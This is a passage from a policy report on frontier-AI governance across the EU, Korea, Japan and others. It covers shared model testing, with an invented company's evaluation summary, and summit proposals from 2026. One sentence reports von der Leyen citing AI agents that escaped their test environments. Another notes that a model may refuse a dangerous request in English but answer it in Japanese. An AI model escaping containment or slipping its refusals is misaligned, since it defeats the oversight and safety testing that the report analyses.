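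The EU had less influence on South Korea's frontier rules. Their threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order, and the EU's Code of Practice was still a first draft shortly before the final vote on the Korean act. This fits quite well with Siegmann and Anderljung's 2022 forecast that the EU would mainly influence rules for high-risk uses.

Japan chose a lighter law, the AI Promotion Act, which passed in May 2025 and has no compute threshold or fines. It obliges companies to cooperate with government measures, and lets the government study cases of harm and give companies guidance. It also directs the government to write guidelines in line with international norms. Japan led the G7 in 2023, when the group produced its voluntary code for AI developers, so it can follow an international standard it helped write without copying the EU's law.

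### Testing models together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is meant to help countries with such different laws agree on how to test AI models. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They compare methods and run joint tests, but the Network has no authority over companies.

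In the first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and found that small differences in method could change the results. A regulator who sees only final scores may therefore conclude that two models differ when only the testing methods did.

### The case for reusable reports

Joel Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks shared testing could give the EU more influence than its bans or fines. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that companies will treat the EU's requirements as their default if meeting them costs less than preparing separate evidence for every country. Other governments would only need to accept a report that a company had already written for Brussels, without adopting the AI Act themselves.

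Christoph's argument is a version of the de facto Brussels effect, but it relies on the cost of proving twice that one product is safe, rather than the cost of making two versions of a product, as in Bradford's theory. The effect could therefore extend even to paperwork, which companies can otherwise easily confine to Europe.

Christoph expects the argument to apply mainly to countries that import AI. A country that wants its own AI industry may prefer its own testing system, even an expensive one, because running it builds local expertise. South Korea and Japan want their own AI industries, so they may be harder to persuade than a country that only buys AI services.

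#### One test for Brussels and Tokyo

Christoph's example is a regulator in Tokyo who must decide whether to rely on a test made for the EU. The regulator needs to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they tried to draw out its abilities, which statistical methods they used and which hazards they covered. Christoph would add the evaluators' credentials and the test's known limitations to this list.

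Suppose Norvale, the invented company whose deadlines illustrated the Code, has had its model tested for cyberattack capabilities. Its summary for the AI Office might read as follows:

| Item | Norvale's summary | What the regulator in Tokyo learns |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The model released on 1 June, with its safety filters off | Whether Japanese customers use the same model |
| Evaluators | An independent security firm, working for 20 business days | Whether the testers had the skill, time and independence for the job |
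| Access | "Grey-box": the testers saw some of the model's internal workings | What they could have missed |
| Elicitation | One attempt at each task, with common hacking tools | How hard they pushed the model |
| Result | Success in 10 of 200 tasks, or 5% | How capable the model seemed, and how certain the figure is |
| Hazards | Cyberattacks only | That Tokyo needs other evidence on weapons |
| Limitations | All instructions in English | That the model might behave differently in Japanese |

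The number of tasks matters because luck affects the score more in a small test. Ten successes in 200 tasks is a 5% success rate, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 9%. One success in 20 tasks is also 5%, but the interval is about 1% to 24%. A regulator willing to accept a success rate of up to 10% could rely on the first result but not the second.

The number of attempts matters even more. An attacker who fails can usually try again. If the model had an independent 5% chance of success on every attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten would be:

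1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The Tokyo regulator might therefore accept Norvale's test as sound but ask for another with repeated attempts, which would still be less work than starting again. If Norvale had reported only "5%", the regulator would have had to repeat the whole test or trust the company's figure.

Practical obstacles would remain even with a common format. The AI Office receives Model Reports in confidence, so Norvale would probably have to send its summary to Tokyo itself. The Code also does not require tests in several languages, even though a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Japanese. Japanese law does not require a company to submit such a report before releasing a model. South Korea may be a better place to start, because a company covered by Article 32 already has to report to the Korean ministry and could reuse much of what it wrote for the AI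 Office.

#### The standards available and those still missing

Christoph's survey in February 2026 found many of the pieces in place but few agreed rules for using them together:

| Subject | Available | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons that covers twelve kinds of hazard; criteria proposed by RAND researchers | Agreed methods that make results comparable across countries |
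| Evaluators | AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum on testers' independence, access and transparency | Enough qualified evaluators, and a simple way to accredit them |
| Reports | The Code's requirements for Model Reports | A common template for summarising an evaluation |
| European technical standards | Drafts from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, mainly for high-risk uses | Equivalent standards for frontier models |
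| Incidents | An EU reporting template, and a common reporting framework from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | Complete criteria for a serious incident, and a system for using incident data to improve tests |

The RAND researchers proposed judging evaluations by whether they measure what they claim to measure, whether their results hold outside the test, whether other people can repeat them, and whether regulators elsewhere can use them. They suggested a European task force to turn these principles into standards.

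Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish a template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, and wanted the Network to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. Britain, which coordinates the Network in 2026, had promised to publish guidance on best practice that year. Christoph does not ask countries to agree on how much risk is acceptable, so Japan could read Norvale's summary and approve a model that the EU would reject.

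That makes agreement easier, but it also limits how much of the EU's approach would spread abroad. A company could use the European template everywhere without applying the Code's rule that it must stop when a risk is unacceptable. If the Network wrote the template, the UK, Singapore and the US would deserve as much credit for its success as the EU.

### What the EU learns from others

That kind of shared authorship is closer to experimentalist governance, which Crum prefers to the Brussels effect. The political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin developed the theory for problems on which governments share a broad aim but don't know which policies will work. Under this approach, the EU would learn as much from other governments as they learned from it. As governments watch and copy one another, their rules may converge over time, or remain different where conditions differ.

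Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum and tests them partly against the text of the AI Act. He reasons that a law meant to become the world's standard should be clear and coherent, while one written by lawmakers who expected to keep learning would be more open-ended. He finds the Act mostly procedural and incremental, which favours experimentalism. Article 55, for example, leaves its methods to later codes and standards.

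He also argues that companies see benefits as well as burdens in AI regulation. Customers may distrust a technology with such uncertain risks, and a company cannot easily vouch for its own product. Companies may therefore welcome rules that make their products more trustworthy, which gives a government more room to develop its own approach instead of accepting Europe's.

The Code offers some support for this view, because its drafters adopted the companies' risk tiers and responded to researchers' criticisms of them. But under the theory, governments must also revise their existing rules after seeing how others' rules have worked, which goes further than the coevolution CSIS describes in the American states. The EU has been slow to revise its compute threshold, even though South Korea and three American states have chosen a higher one.

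The Code's planned two-year review cycle will be a better test of whether the EU learns in the way Crum describes. For example, the EU would be learning in this way if it added an audit like Illinois's to the Code after Illinois's annual audits exposed broken promises that the Code's external evaluations had missed.

### Von der Leyen's call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of the US company Anthropic published an essay arguing that developers must "pace the frontier". Four days later, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen borrowed the phrase in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament.

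She warned that new models would make hacking possible "on a level we never thought possible" and would soon reach Europe's adversaries. She also pointed to the dangers of models that help improve themselves, and to agents that had escaped their test environments. Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026) reports that she cited the heads of leading AI companies as saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models, and argued that governments should be equally clear.

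Von der Leyen's proposals were modest by comparison. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists two on frontier safety. The first is a meeting with the main developers on how Europe could support "ongoing industry efforts" to control the pace. The second is further work on testing, verification and early warning with partner countries, including Canada and Britain. She did not announce a legal limit on training or a new duty for companies.

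According to Eunews' *AI and climate* (2026), she still called the AI Act crucial because it put the EU "in a position to help shape global efforts" on AI safety. Her claim was more cautious than the Council's 2024 statement that the Act could set a global standard. She also said that Europe did not need to develop frontier technology itself to benefit most from it.

Reactions to the speech were mixed. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) quotes Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute, who was unhappy that von der Leyen had copied Amodei's language "almost wholesale". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute found her unusually direct about the risks, but said Brussels still lacked clear red lines and a plan for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Nicole Lemke of interface saw the planned meeting as a sign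 that the EU wanted a role in governing frontier AI, and warned that it would need enough technical expertise of its own.

Lemke's warning also applies to the AI Office's inquiries. A regulator that depends on companies to explain their models will struggle to judge whether the pace those companies propose is safe or just convenient for them.

### The Finnish and Norwegian proposal

On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, proposed going further. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they and other leaders ask for three things:

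- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted testing.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

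The first signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the heads of government of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and Spain. Neither South Korea nor Japan was on the list. Von der Leyen signed, but the leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states did, so the Commission's support did not amount to a common European position. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* noted that France, Italy and Poland were missing.

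The first two requests resemble the EU's rules, but the text does not mention the AI Act, and company policies and the Seoul commitments contain similar ideas. The text is better evidence that many governments now want such measures than that they want the EU's version.

The third request goes beyond anything in the AI Act. Støre compared the new body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites under agreements with the countries concerned. An equivalent for AI would need access to frontier developers' records and data centres. Most of these are in the United States and China, which did not sign.

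The proposal is also still vague. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the capability thresholds. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but wanted to keep other options open so that countries would not reject the idea only because of its link to the UN. Støre thought the G7 or the G20 might be a more focused setting.

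### American opposition and China's position

The Trump administration had rejected global AI governance before the proposal appeared. At a summit in Washington in June, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

On 22 September, the day after the Finnish and Norwegian announcement, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts his speech with the position of Amodei and Altman, who were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. The main companies that an international body would monitor were therefore more open to such oversight than their own government was.

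Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, explained the objection to the Security Council the next day. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that he supported international dialogue but said that Americans' representatives would make rules for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people. Taken literally, this principle leaves the EU free to regulate models sold in Europe but rules out giving an international institution authority over American developers.

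China is closer to Europe on the need for common rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that countries should agree on a global framework "at an early date". He also criticised the American effort to build AI supply chains that depend less on China, as The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports. The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for dangerous AI incidents, but Trump said he did not want deeper cooperation because the United States was ahead, and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

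This makes technical cooperation more promising than a new institution, at least in the near term. The United States was still a member of the testing Network in February 2026, and membership lets it compare test methods without accepting outside authority over its companies.

### The Paris Call and the EU's next steps

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online to try to bring governments and companies together without first creating an institution. NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026) lists his three priorities as independent and public assessment of the most advanced models, better sharing of warnings about serious incidents, and more responsibility for developers. The Élysée published the joint text as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

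Seven companies signed the call, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. They promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. If companies fill the directory, outsiders could learn more from it than from the Code's public summaries. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, so the call has the same weakness as the Seoul commitments.

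Differences remained among the participants. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchange on risk assessment but said that states could take different approaches to overseeing models. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, planned to make AI a priority when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Three days after the meeting, Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing and working towards more compatible rules, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*.

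EU ministers discussed an international agreement in Brussels on 1 December. According to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should take a common position and initiate such an agreement. Hungary had also proposed placing external evaluators inside the laboratories that develop advanced models, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had promised. TASR's *Ministerstvo* reports that Slovakia supported sharing testing capacity across the EU. That could help smaller countries judge a company's evidence without building their own testing institutes.

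The ministers' statements did not commit the EU to a particular treaty or institution. The EU's national leaders had already held their first detailed discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin and planned to return to the subject on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.
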